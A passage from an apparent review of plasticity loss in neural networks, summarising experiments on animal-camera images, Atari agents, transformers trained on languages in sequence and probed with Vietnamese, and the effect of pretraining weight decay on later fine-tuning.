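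Layer normalisation and L2 together helped on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras. The network trained for 20 rounds of 2,000 updates, changing location between rounds. Networks with both treatments reached a lower loss on later locations than untreated ones, and the gap widened over time. Some locations are harder than others, so the untreated network's scores did not fall steadily. The result supports the random-label findings on natural data, but only for trainability, because the team measured the loss on the training photographs.

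AdamO also worked on games. *Dynamical Isometry* cycled agents 20 times through four miniature Atari games, with 15 million steps per game and the input channels rearranged at every switch. The standard agent lost its ability to learn, while agents trained with AdamO performed consistently.

### Language models learning a new language

The most extensive test of plasticity in language models uses ordinary text. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the AI company Zyphra trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings). The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese,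 a language left out of the main training. They scored the copy by the area under its validation loss curve, so learning Vietnamese faster gives a lower score.

Learning the other languages helped at first, especially in larger models. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by more than 1.5%, and a 53-million-parameter model's by 0.5%. But every model eventually began to get worse, the two smallest straight after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The team reset the optimiser at the start of each task, so out-of-date averages in the optimiser cannot be the cause.

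They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and T the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the score starts to rise. The table gives some of its predictions.

| Parameters | Tasks before decline | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 | 40 billion | 4,000 |
| 100 million | 54 | 270 billion | 2,700 |
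| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Because the exponent is below 1, the delay grows more slowly than the model: one with ten times as many parameters begins to decline after about 6.7 times as many tokens. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the largest model tested, and the models with 12 million and 53 million parameters already fit the curve poorly. But the predictions agree with results the team cite from Springer and colleagues (2025), who found worse fine-tuning in one-billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens, but no consistent effect at seven billion parameters. According to Zyphra's *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, the decline begins at token counts that are practical for small models, though generally above those recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

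The decline also occurred without switching between languages. The models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese even when the team trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages. After 475 billion tokens, the 27-million-parameter model was learning Vietnamese more slowly than at its first probe. When the languages alternated, it reached that point after 320 billion. Random-string experiments always replace one set of strings with another, so they cannot measure how much of its ability to learn a model would have lost through long training alone.

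These results differ from a collapse on random labels because the changes are small and the team compared each model with its own first probe, not with a fresh network. A model could get worse by this measure and still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one. The decline is a warning about very long training, but it does not show plasticity loss in the sense of falling behind a fresh network.

Some of the internal changes resemble those in image networks. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, and average weight size tended to grow in most models. But neither measure consistently tracked the decline in learning ability. The 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese after the fifth cycle, although its share of dormant units did not rise.

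### Stronger weight decay before fine-tuning

Weight decay during pretraining also affects how well a language model learns later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with Llama 2 and OLMo 2 architectures using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematical reasoning, medical questions and safety training. The usual default weight decay is 0.1. The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest loss after pretraining with the one that gave the best average results after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

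| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that predicted text best was not the one that benefited most from further training. This held when the researchers varied the pretraining learning rate and several fine-tuning settings. They measured plasticity by performance on the new task after fine-tuning, which reflects both the model's ability to learn and the useful knowledge it already had.

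Their explanation gives a reason to doubt that random strings would produce the same ranking. Stronger weight decay reduced overfitting to the pretraining data and lowered the rank of the attention matrices, and Han and colleagues suggest that both changes may help a model adapt. But Kumar and colleagues proposed that a loss of rank was one reason L2 failed on random labels. A simpler, lower-rank model might learn a reasoning task better but memorise a patternless string more slowly.

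Neither the Zyphra team nor Han and colleagues trained their models on random strings, so the link between memorising strings and learning meaningful text remains untested. It is worth testing, if only because memorising strings takes so little compute. In a summary of their work, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), Han and colleagues ask whether a measure that needs less compute could replace rounds of fine-tuning. Fifty updates on a 1,024-letter string process about 51,000 tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 5 billion in one Vietnamese probe. Researchers could give both tests to the same saved copies of a model and see whether the copies that memorise strings more slowly also learn Vietnamese more slowly. They would need to do this at many points in training, because a model's first few strings mostly show how quickly it gets used to the task.
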